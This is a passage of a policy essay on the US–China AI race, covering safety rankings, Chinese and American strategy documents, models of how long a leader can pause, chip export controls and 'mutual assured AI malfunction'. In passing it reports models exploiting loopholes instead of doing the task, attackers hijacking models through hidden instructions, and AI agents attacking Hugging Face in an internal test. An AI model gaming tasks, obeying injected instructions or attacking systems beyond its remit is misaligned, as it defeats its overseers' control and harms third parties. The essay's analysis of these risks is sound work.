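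The low grades fit the idea that developers who are behind take more risks, but they fit other explanations equally well. For example, the lower-ranked companies generally have less money for safety staff. Mistral came last although it is based outside the two leading countries, in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules.

Models can be tested even when their developers haven't published safety policies. The American start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker in December 2026 that compares models on 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures how often a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task it was given. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of attempts, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it in 62.8%. Models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so were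 models from the American company Nvidia.

Another benchmark measures whether an attacker can take over a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the most vulnerable model. Nemotron is open-weight, and open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Since most leading Chinese models are open-weight, a gap between Chinese and American models on these tests may partly reflect how companies release them.

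## Are the United States and China racing for the same thing?

In most models of the race, both countries want the same thing. This assumption may be wrong if the United States wants superintelligence while China mainly wants AI for its factories and hospitals.

The two governments' documents show a less clear contrast. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House writes that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set world standards and gain economic and military benefits. That goal concerns markets and use as much as having the most capable model, and the plan's introduction doesn't mention AGI. The White House even blames slow adoption by large organisations, rather than a lack of good models, for holding AI back. American official language moved closer to the AGI race in September 2026 with the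 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though the accord doesn't set a goal of building superintelligence.

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) set out China's ambition to lead in AI and refers to a "first-mover advantage". China was to keep up with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan a year. The plan also covers national defence. ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* quotes OpenAI's claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". That date matches the plan, but the plan measures success by research, industry and applications.

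Later Chinese documents put more weight on adoption. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, the State Council set targets for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The *15th Five-Year Plan* (2026–2030) extends the initiative to science, industry, consumer goods and public services. The economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), he finds the Chinese plan strikingly similar to the American plan. Both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, aim to speed up its development and use, and favour open models despite the risks. They differ most over the role of the state, as the US government wants to remove rules while the Chinese government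 wants to direct investment.

### The case that Beijing wants applications

Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries, and are not trying to achieve AGI (Chan 2026). Chan said China is running "several different AI races", in efficiency, adoption and robotics. For example, the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chinese open models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face.

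Spending also suggests that China is not racing to build AGI. The American Enterprise Institute cited Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years as evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence. That is about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of about nine times as much per company. But Chan attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and capital, so lower spending is weak evidence that China doesn't want to race to AGI.

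In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), Chan suggests why officials in Beijing might not want to race to AGI. They are unsure that today's methods will lead to AGI soon, and they don't seem to think the first country to reach it would keep its advantage. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argues that once someone has proved that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can copy it quickly and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. Beijing also seems to see AI as it saw the internet, which nobody "won". Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, is less sure about this comparison and writes that Beijing considers AI unlike any other general-purpose technology.

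The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a historical reason to think such a strategy could work. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country's rise depends more on spreading general-purpose technologies through its whole economy than on inventing them first. For instance, Germany led in the chemical industry before the First World War, but the United States spread new machine tools and methods more widely and grew into the stronger economy.

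Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, so a focus on adoption may be an attempt to fix a weakness. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China cites China's lower rate of cloud computing use, about 28% compared with 60% in the United States, as one sign of this weakness.

### The case that China wants AGI too

Chinese developers talk about AGI as openly as American ones do. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls AGI a certainty and only a starting point. In a 2025 speech that Chan quotes, he said AI would go on to surpass human intelligence and improve itself. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI, and the heads of Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax have similar aims. Chan accepts this, but his claim is about the Chinese government. In the United States, too, the most explicit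 plans to build AGI come from companies.

The evidence about the Chinese government's aims depends partly on how one term is translated. The five-year plan encourages researchers to explore paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, prefers "general-purpose" in the DigiChina forum, and notes that the government's 2026 annual work report omits the term. Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, replies that the plan's next sentence uses a different term for general-purpose models, so *tongyong rengong zhineng* probably means something else here.

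An older article in the party newspaper People's Daily partly supports her reading. After China's top leaders used the same term in 2023, the article explained it as the opposite of specialised AI, and Chan takes this to mean ordinary general-purpose systems. But the article also called it "strong AI" and described a machine that generalises as people do, which is close to the American idea. On either translation, the plan only promises to "explore" it, which is a weaker commitment than the plan's many promises to "accelerate" other things.

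State support for computing is just as ambiguous. The *15th Five-Year Plan* calls for feasibility studies of very large AI computing clusters and encourages the government to buy computing services. Such a cluster could train a frontier model, but the same passage also promises cheaper computing for small businesses. The state also backs institutes in Beijing, Chongqing and Hefei with AGI in their names.

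Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", but she also questions whether applications and AGI are separate goals. Many leading Chinese researchers think human-level intelligence will require a system that acts in the physical world and learns from the results. If they are right, robots in factories and on the road can collect the data that AGI needs. Zheng Nanning, a professor who holds this view, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session chaired by Xi. The theory is attractive to China because chips are scarce there, and it relies more on manufacturing, where China is strong, and less on computing power.

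### Does it matter what Beijing intends?

Chan names three signs that would suggest Beijing had started to sprint for AGI: importing as many Nvidia chips as it could, taking over private data centres for a central project, and stopping companies from giving away their best models. He saw none of these signs in February 2026.

The last two tests would also suggest that the United States is not racing, since Washington has left data centres in private hands and its Action Plan encourages open-weight models. These tests could therefore detect a state crash programme, but not a race between companies like the one in America. China's position on open models may also have begun to change. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese developers said the government was not pressing them to close their models, but public reports suggested that Beijing was considering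 limits on exports of advanced ones.

Qian considers what Chinese laboratories can do a better guide than what they or the government say. Automating programming and research is useful to a company whatever it believes about AGI. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as a purely commercial company, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that found more than 100 new model designs in two days and fed its own experience back into training. Neither described this as a step towards recursive self-improvement, though American developers probably would have. These are the organisations' own claims, and it is much easier to produce many designs than good ones.

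Aims can also change quickly. China published its 2017 plan the year after DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players. ChinaTalk concluded from its debate on whether China is racing to AGI that the sceptics had the stronger case, but that DeepSeek's success had brought more high-level meetings and investment (quoted in the LessWrong post *Comprehensive up-to-date resources*). Dean Ball, who helped write the American plan, warns in an interview quoted by Qian that a country that came to believe in AGI late would pay more to catch up, and that the results could be dangerous.

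China's aims could change faster than its supply of chips. Even if Beijing had taken every AI chip in the country for a single project at the end of 2025, the project could have had only about as much compute as OpenAI, and no chips would have been left for any other use of AI in China. A change of aims would therefore matter most if the chip shortage eased or a new method needed much less compute.

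### How talk of a race can start one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even when nobody is racing. It makes governments afraid of one another, crowds out discussion of how to develop AI safely, and can push a rival into racing. They treated this as a separate danger from the race itself and from what the winner might do. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was sprinting to superintelligence, but that the United States could create a real rival by racing against an imagined one.

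The missile race that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe shows how large such a misjudgement can be. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, when the real number was four.

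The 1958 figure described what Soviet industry could build, but Soviet leaders chose not to build many of their first missile, which was clumsy and hard to protect, and waited for a better one. Anyone who plans around a rival's capability alone risks treating an estimate of what it could do as a forecast of what it will do.

When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their launchers in 1972, the United States had 1,054 and the Soviet Union had about 1,600, so the once imaginary gap was now real. The Soviet build-up also had other causes, including the humiliation of the Cuban missile crisis, and nobody knows how many missiles the Soviet Union would have built if the United States had stopped earlier.

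Something similar may already have happened with chips. The American export controls were partly an attempt to keep a lead in AGI. In his testimony, Chan says the controls sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese state and turned a slow effort to make chips at home into a national priority that resembles the Manhattan Project. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but the controls made that goal far more urgent. They also slowed Chinese AI in the short run, as their supporters wanted.

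Rhetoric can't fully explain the AI race. American and Chinese companies would compete for customers even if no politician had ever mentioned a race, and the Chinese government set its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 before most US policymakers were paying attention to the technology.

### The China argument in Washington, and Beijing's answer

The White House uses the race as an argument against regulation. It writes that American companies "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" to stay ahead. The Action Plan tells agencies to repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI rules when deciding how much federal money it gets. It also orders a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations that began under Biden, to check whether they burden innovation. States may still pass "prudent" laws that don't restrict innovation too much.

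Companies make the same argument. OpenAI gave its warning about 2030 in a 2025 submission to the government that also asked for relief from state AI laws. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* reports that in November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicted that China would win the race, and cited its looser regulation and energy subsidies. About a week earlier, Trump had said he would keep Nvidia's best chips out of China.

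China fits this argument poorly, because its developers must submit public chatbots for a security assessment and still remain within months of the frontier. Rules can also speed up deployment. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang notes in the DigiChina forum that robotaxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities but only six American ones, and credits Chinese regulators with clearing a legal path for them. The White House itself lists the lack of clear standards for managing risk among the reasons that hospitals and other critical sectors are slow to adopt AI. None of this proves that a strict limit on training frontier models would have little effect on progress, since such a limit would slow a developer in a way that China's rules on content do not.

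Beijing has generally answered calls for caution by saying that safety and speed go together. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver needs working brakes before pressing the accelerator. In both AI Plus and the five-year plan, the government promises risk monitoring or safety rules alongside faster development. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2026, Xi again presented AI as a public good and promoted a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai. None of its 29 founding members is a major Western democracy.

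These proposals offer other countries access to AI and a say in its rules, but would not make anyone develop it more slowly. China also has a reason to distrust a slowdown. If both countries stopped now, the United States would keep its lead, and the American government says it wants that lead to be "unquestioned and unchallenged".

### If only one country is racing

In Roussel and colleagues' model, China's best choice depends on what it expects to gain from winning. In the earlier example with equal rivals, both countries believed that the winner takes everything (W = 1). Suppose the United States still believes this, but China expects to catch up if it loses and so sees little advantage in winning (W = 0.2). Whatever the United States does, China then does better by pausing, unless it considers a catastrophe a very small loss (C below about 0.13).

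For the United States, the thresholds for C are still about 1.2 and 4.7. When C is between them, the American choice depends entirely on what Washington believes about China, and a false belief is enough to start a race. If Beijing then concluded that the Americans were right about the prize, its own W would rise to 1 and it would also have a reason to race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described this danger.

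In the model, a country that pauses still wins a quarter of the time against an equal rival that races. China could therefore arrive first without trying to, so its lack of interest doesn't guarantee safety for the United States.

If China would never race, it could not restrain the United States by threatening to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, at a hazard of 0.7, two rivals can hold each other to a slower pace because both would lose if the race resumed. If one of them kept to that pace whatever happened, the other would get a payoff of 0.455 by racing and 0.400 by slowing down too. Without a Chinese threat to race, only its own fear of a disaster could restrain the United States.

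## Does a larger American lead make the race safer?

A country that is ahead can slow down for a while and still finish first. Amodei (2026) bases a plan for the AI industry on this idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. He also worries that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the internet.

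Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. He thinks they can learn much more from today's models, and that "an extra year or two" of work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

The American lead limits how long this slowdown could last. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He fears that if they slowed by more, the Chinese projects would either neglect alignment or give Beijing the means to dominate democracies militarily.

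Amodei therefore wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He wants to keep advanced chips from China and act against smuggling and unauthorised distillation. In a July letter, reported in *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), he argued that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, though distillation partly makes up for the shortage.

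Most estimates put the American lead at four to eight months, less than the year or two Amodei wants. The plan can work only if China slows down when American companies do, or if the lead grows.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that depends partly on the leader's progress:

follower's speed = a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the gap between the two countries, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

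Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace, so it makes one month's worth of progress every month. Of that, 0.2 months comes from its own research and 0.8 months from diffusion, which is equal to about 13% of the six-month gap. The table shows the results of Gan's formula if the leader then halts.

| Months after the halt | Remaining gap, in months of progress | Follower's speed | Share of speed from diffusion |
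|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |

The follower takes 12 months to close a six-month gap because it has less left to copy as it catches up. It covers the last stretch mostly through its own research, which is slow. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would keep its original speed and close the gap in six months.

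A leader can also slow down without halting. At half speed in this example, its lead would shrink to about two months of progress and then stay there. A later halt could then last just under seven months, instead of 12, before the follower caught up. If the leader moved more slowly than the follower could through its own research alone, it would eventually lose the lead.

Gan's full model adds growing compute and AI that speeds up research. Diffusion then supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, and the follower again takes 12 months to catch up. Gan derived the 81% by working backwards from the 12 months and the six-month lag, both of which are judgements from the AI Futures Project. The model therefore shows how a six-month lead could allow a year's pause, but it is not independent evidence that it would.

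Some outside evidence supports a large role for diffusion. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. The estimate draws on research by the think tank IFP, which finds that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on past trends, this advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months, but IFP thinks distillation lets the Chinese laboratories close half of that gap.

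The same compute ratio also suggests that Gan's 12 months is too long. In his model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a country with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would do research a quarter as fast. Gan gets 12 months by assuming that the follower does research at only 0.13 times the leader's speed. He calculates that a follower at 0.27 would catch up in 9.1 months, so a ratio of 16 to 1 would allow a pause of a little over nine months.

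### Why slowing only the leader can backfire

Gan also calculates the risk of disaster during the takeoff period from his model of competing companies. By the end of this period, AI surpasses human scientists. A leader at full speed again takes 18 months to get through it and, if the follower is ignored, has a 75% chance of causing a disaster. Gan assumes that the follower races throughout and that its safety knowledge grows half as fast as that of a leader at full speed.

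| What the leader does | Disaster from the leader | Disaster from the follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 19% | 10% | 29% |
| Pauses for 12 months and uses all its compute for customers | 53% | 18% | 71% |
| Uses 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety throughout | 11% | 31% | 41% |
| Keeps its monthly risk under a ceiling | 49% | 47% | 97% |
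| Uses only older models for research | 51% | 36% | 87% |

(Some totals differ from the sum of their parts because of rounding.)

The last two rules make the world less safe, although they would reduce the leader's own risk to 65% and 68% if it had no rival. Both slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff period, when its systems are most powerful. The follower, which knows less about safety, then nearly catches up, and both countries run very dangerous systems for longer. A pause at the start delays the leader while its systems are still relatively safe. So in this model, a country should use its lead to slow down early. Anthropic's rule that a new model must wait 14 days before it helps with research is a mild version of the rule in the last row.

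Gan stresses that these results are for an illustrative scenario, and they change with his assumptions. If the takeoff period lasted 36 months at full speed, even the best-timed pause of about 12 months would leave a 49% risk.

An even more important assumption is that all danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff period, for example because it intervenes to protect everyone. If the follower instead goes on to complete the period too, the 12-month pause lowers the total risk only from 99% to 94%.

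### Two ways to extend the lead

A government can try to slow the follower's own research or reduce diffusion. In Gan's model, cutting the speed of the follower's research by a quarter extends the leader's longest safe pause from 12 to 13.5 months. If the leader uses the extra time, the risk falls from 29% to 24%. But research speed rises only with the square root of compute, so slowing the follower's research by a quarter would require a 44% cut in its research compute.

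Halving diffusion does more, extending the pause to about 15 months and lowering the risk to 18%. American companies may therefore gain at least as much from protecting their methods as from keeping chips out of China, though Gan doesn't estimate what either measure would cost. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic's new defences may have reduced the amount of data distillers collect by 90–99%. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around these defences, and methods also spread through theft, published research and gossip.

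Companies could also wait longer before releasing finished models. ChinaTalk argues that this need not reduce the American lead much, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. If distillation gives them six months of progress, delaying American releases by six months would deprive them of about six months of new material to distill. But the delay would not slow the development of new models inside American companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so delaying releases would not have prevented the attack.

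### What the export controls cover

American export controls are the main policy for slowing China's own research. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* traces them to a 2018 law that closed gaps in earlier rules. Washington coordinated the October 2022 controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment with the Netherlands and Japan. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls worldwide, sorting countries into three tiers for chip licences. The second Trump administration withdrew that system.

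Trump has kept the ban on the best chips but relaxed the rules for weaker ones. In 2025 his administration blocked and then allowed sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Critics, including former officials from Trump's first administration, called the reversal "a strategic misstep" (Phenomenal World, 2025). Lawder reported that by May 2026 the government had also cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip (*US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026).

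China has mostly avoided the H200 chip to develop its own industry, according to NDTV. In September 2026, the United States had still not taken tougher action against chip smuggling in South-East Asia or imposed sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation. One reason is that China can restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. American data centres also depend on Chinese components. Chinese companies could still rent the best chips abroad, though the Commerce Department partly closed this gap in November.

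### Have the controls worked?

Chinese developers are short of compute, which Brookings attributes to limited capital as well as export controls. IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the controls might add to the American lead. If a 16-fold compute advantage yields a 13-month lead, each of its four doublings adds a little over three months. Controls that halved China's compute would therefore extend the lead by about that much, though Chinese developers would make up some of that time through distillation.

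Nobody can check this by seeing how China would have done without the controls. Epoch AI's measurements of the lag begin in 2023, after the main controls took effect, so we can't use them to compare the lag before and after. The controls also took time to work, because Chinese companies had stockpiled parts and smugglers brought in more chips. NDTV says China has continuously narrowed the gap despite the restrictions, but CAISI's tests suggest the gap has grown.

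Supporters of export controls expect their effect to increase. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China* cites a forecast that Huawei's total computing power will equal 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor in China's progress that the United States can control. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the controls also serve its commercial interests.

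### Do controls make China more hostile?

Beijing objected to Amodei's essay within two days. A foreign ministry spokesperson said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to compute.

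Some Chinese researchers are hostile too. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a viral post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu wrote that he keeps working on AI partly because other companies would build it anyway. He compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Most of the comments supported him, though the commenters may not represent Chinese researchers in general.

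The American reply is that a lead makes China willing to negotiate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead, according to Lawder. The two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September, while the controls were in force, but that agreement requires little of either side. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If so, a lead may help start negotiations, but insisting on keeping it could make them fail.

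Critics also say that the controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, and Chan's testimony about their "shockwaves" supports this. If those efforts succeeded, Washington would have less leverage over China. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, adds that China would have less to lose by invading Taiwan if it no longer depended on the American economy, though he still favours denying it technology that threatens American security. Supporters of the controls can point out that Beijing avoided the H200 even when it could buy it, so relaxing the rules now would probably not end its push for self-sufficiency.

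### Would a distant follower take more risks?

Whether a larger lead makes the race safer depends on the model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a larger lead can take more precautions, but in Stafford and colleagues' model, a follower that hates to lose may gamble on a technology it barely understands. Gan's model doesn't answer the question, because its follower takes the same precautions however far behind it is.

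A follower that is far behind also has weaker systems, so its gambles may do less harm. In Gan's model, the follower causes no danger until it reaches the start of the takeoff period. It may also see no point in gambling if it has almost no chance of winning. The most dangerous lead could therefore be a moderate one, which alarms the follower but leaves it some hope of winning. Nobody knows whether a lead of four to eight months fits that description.

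A larger lead could make the race less safe if the follower responded with force instead of faster development. Bauschard warns that China might see an overwhelming American lead as "a closing window", and act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent.

A wide lead also has mixed effects on mutual restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a much slower rival cannot threaten to race hard enough to restrain the leader. Gan's analysis of agreements suggests that a wide lead can help restraint, because when two countries are close, each has less time to respond if the other cheats.

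### Would the United States spend its lead on safety?

The current American government shows little wish to slow down AI. Trump called efforts to make his administration do so a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, according to KPBS. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he has also said "whoever wins AI wins". Bessent describes China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). Officials who think this way may want to keep any extra months of lead.

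No single company can use the national lead to slow down either. If Anthropic stopped for six months, it might stay ahead of China, but not of OpenAI and Google. In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation that would bind all the American companies. It would require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A comfortable lead could make such a law easier to pass, since it weakens the objection that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without an agreement with China.

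The law would also have to specify how companies use the time. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause leaves a 29% risk if the leader works on safety, but a 71% risk if it stops safety research and uses all its compute to serve customers.

### Who would check the leader?

A large enough lead could be dangerous in itself. According to Kumari, Sam Altman considers the concentration of power in one person or company one of the two main risks of AI. Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI could escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that AI will obey whichever country owns it.

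Amodei replies that a Chinese lead would be worse. In his July letter, he warned that authoritarian governments could use AI to gain permanent military superiority or to impose extreme repression on their own people. Someone can agree and still not want any country to be so far ahead that nobody can resist it. A lead of a few months or a year might not give the United States that kind of power, particularly if AI's military value grows gradually.

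But the low risk Gan calculates for a pause depends on the leader, once it finishes, ending the danger from its rival. Unless China agreed to stop, the United States would need the power to shut down or neutralise the AI programme of a nuclear-armed state. The lead reduces the risk most when the winner would be hardest for other countries, and perhaps American citizens, to restrain.

Sharing safety research would depend less on that power. Suppose both countries complete the takeoff period and the leader pauses for 12 months. In Gan's model, the risk is 94% if the follower relies only on its own safety research, and 47% if it also adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

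## Could the threat of sabotage restrain both sides?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two rivals restrain each other by threatening to race. That threat is weak if it comes from a country with far less compute, but such a country could instead threaten to disable the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

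Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, China is in danger. If it keeps control, China may be at its mercy, though critics dispute that. Either way, China has a reason to stop the project, and the United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one. If each country expects the other to sabotage its project, neither should try to build superintelligence.

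A government might start with spying and secret interference, then turn to open cyberattacks, and finally strike data centres with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably not be necessary. They believe the two countries are already in this position without a treaty, but would have to work to keep it stable. Each would need to make clear how it would respond to specific actions, build data centres far from cities, and find ways to tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service.

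### Sabotage comes first

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in what each side threatens and when it would act.

| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to superintelligence |
| Timing | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Target | The attacker's country | The project |
| Condition for stability | Weapons that survive a first strike | Projects that remain open to attack |

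*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) objects that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence reliable, including certainty about who attacked and confidence that a counterattack would succeed. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that these are standards for retaliation, while MAIM relies on pre-emption. A developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible.

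Hendrycks and colleagues compare sabotage of AI projects with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. They also recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back even though China did not yet have a bomb, and China tested one in 1964. MAIM requires a government to be willing to attack a rival that already has nuclear weapons, and neither case shows that a government would do so.

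### Seeing the danger in time

A government can see a nuclear attack coming, but it might miss an advance in AI. It can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter just as much, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

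Each government could overestimate or underestimate the other's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack a harmless project. If the United States overlooked a new Chinese model design, it might act too late. Spying could reduce these errors, but both sides would have reasons to block it because it would also help each steal the other's methods. A government that feared an attack might also strike first.

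Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for more openness would help. They are right that a government without a doctrine could also panic, but a doctrine of acting before the danger is certain makes it more likely that a misreading will end in an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an earlier warning he gave with two colleagues at RAND about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

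Even with good information, a government would still have to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem", in which a country advances through many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at the point where a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human involvement. That point may also be hard to identify. MiniMax says AI already writes most of its new code, and no particular percentage would mark the start of fully autonomous research.

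A rival might also have little time to act after the line is crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They report his concern that autonomous research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, and reply that most projections give months or years. If those projections are wrong, they say, states could draw the line earlier. Gan's 18-month scenario falls within their range, but the second half of the progress takes only about three months, and a rival that waited for unmistakable evidence might have to act within that time.

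Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. The example shows that a vague threat can deter, but people would notice a blackout at once, while they might not notice that an AI project had become dangerous.

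### An attack that works more than once

Sabotage might only delay a project. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it across many sites. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues see frontier projects as much more exposed, because they depend on enormous data centres that are hard to hide or protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual and bring its total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Part of the disagreement is about whether an attacker would have to destroy a country's whole AI industry, which may have hundreds of sites, or only its most advanced project, which may rely on a few.

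A delay could still be useful to the attacker. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate, counts sabotage as successful if it sets American development back by at least six months. That delay may not be enough for China to catch up, because China learns so much from American progress. In the earlier example based on Gan's formula, a six-month halt reduces a six-month lead to about two months. The American researchers would also still know their methods, so China would probably have to attack again once they recovered.

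The threat would be stronger against China than against the United States. China has far less compute, so a Chinese developer that lost a large data centre would find it harder to continue elsewhere.

### A threat that is credible but does not start a war

Sabotage could provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar American warnings as evidence that vague threats work. If so, such warnings may deter China from attacking American data centres.

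Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a further objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well go ahead with the project. The LessWrong essay *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* goes further and claims that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium.

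A simple example, with illustrative numbers that do not come from any of these works, shows when the threat of sabotage could restrain both sides. If the leader achieves dominance, its payoff is 10 and its rival's is −10. If the leader holds back, or if sabotage stops it, both get 0. Sabotage also carries some risk of a war that would lower each side's payoff by 50.

| Chance that sabotage works | Leader holds back if the risk of war is above | Rival carries out the threat if the risk is below |
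|---|---|---|
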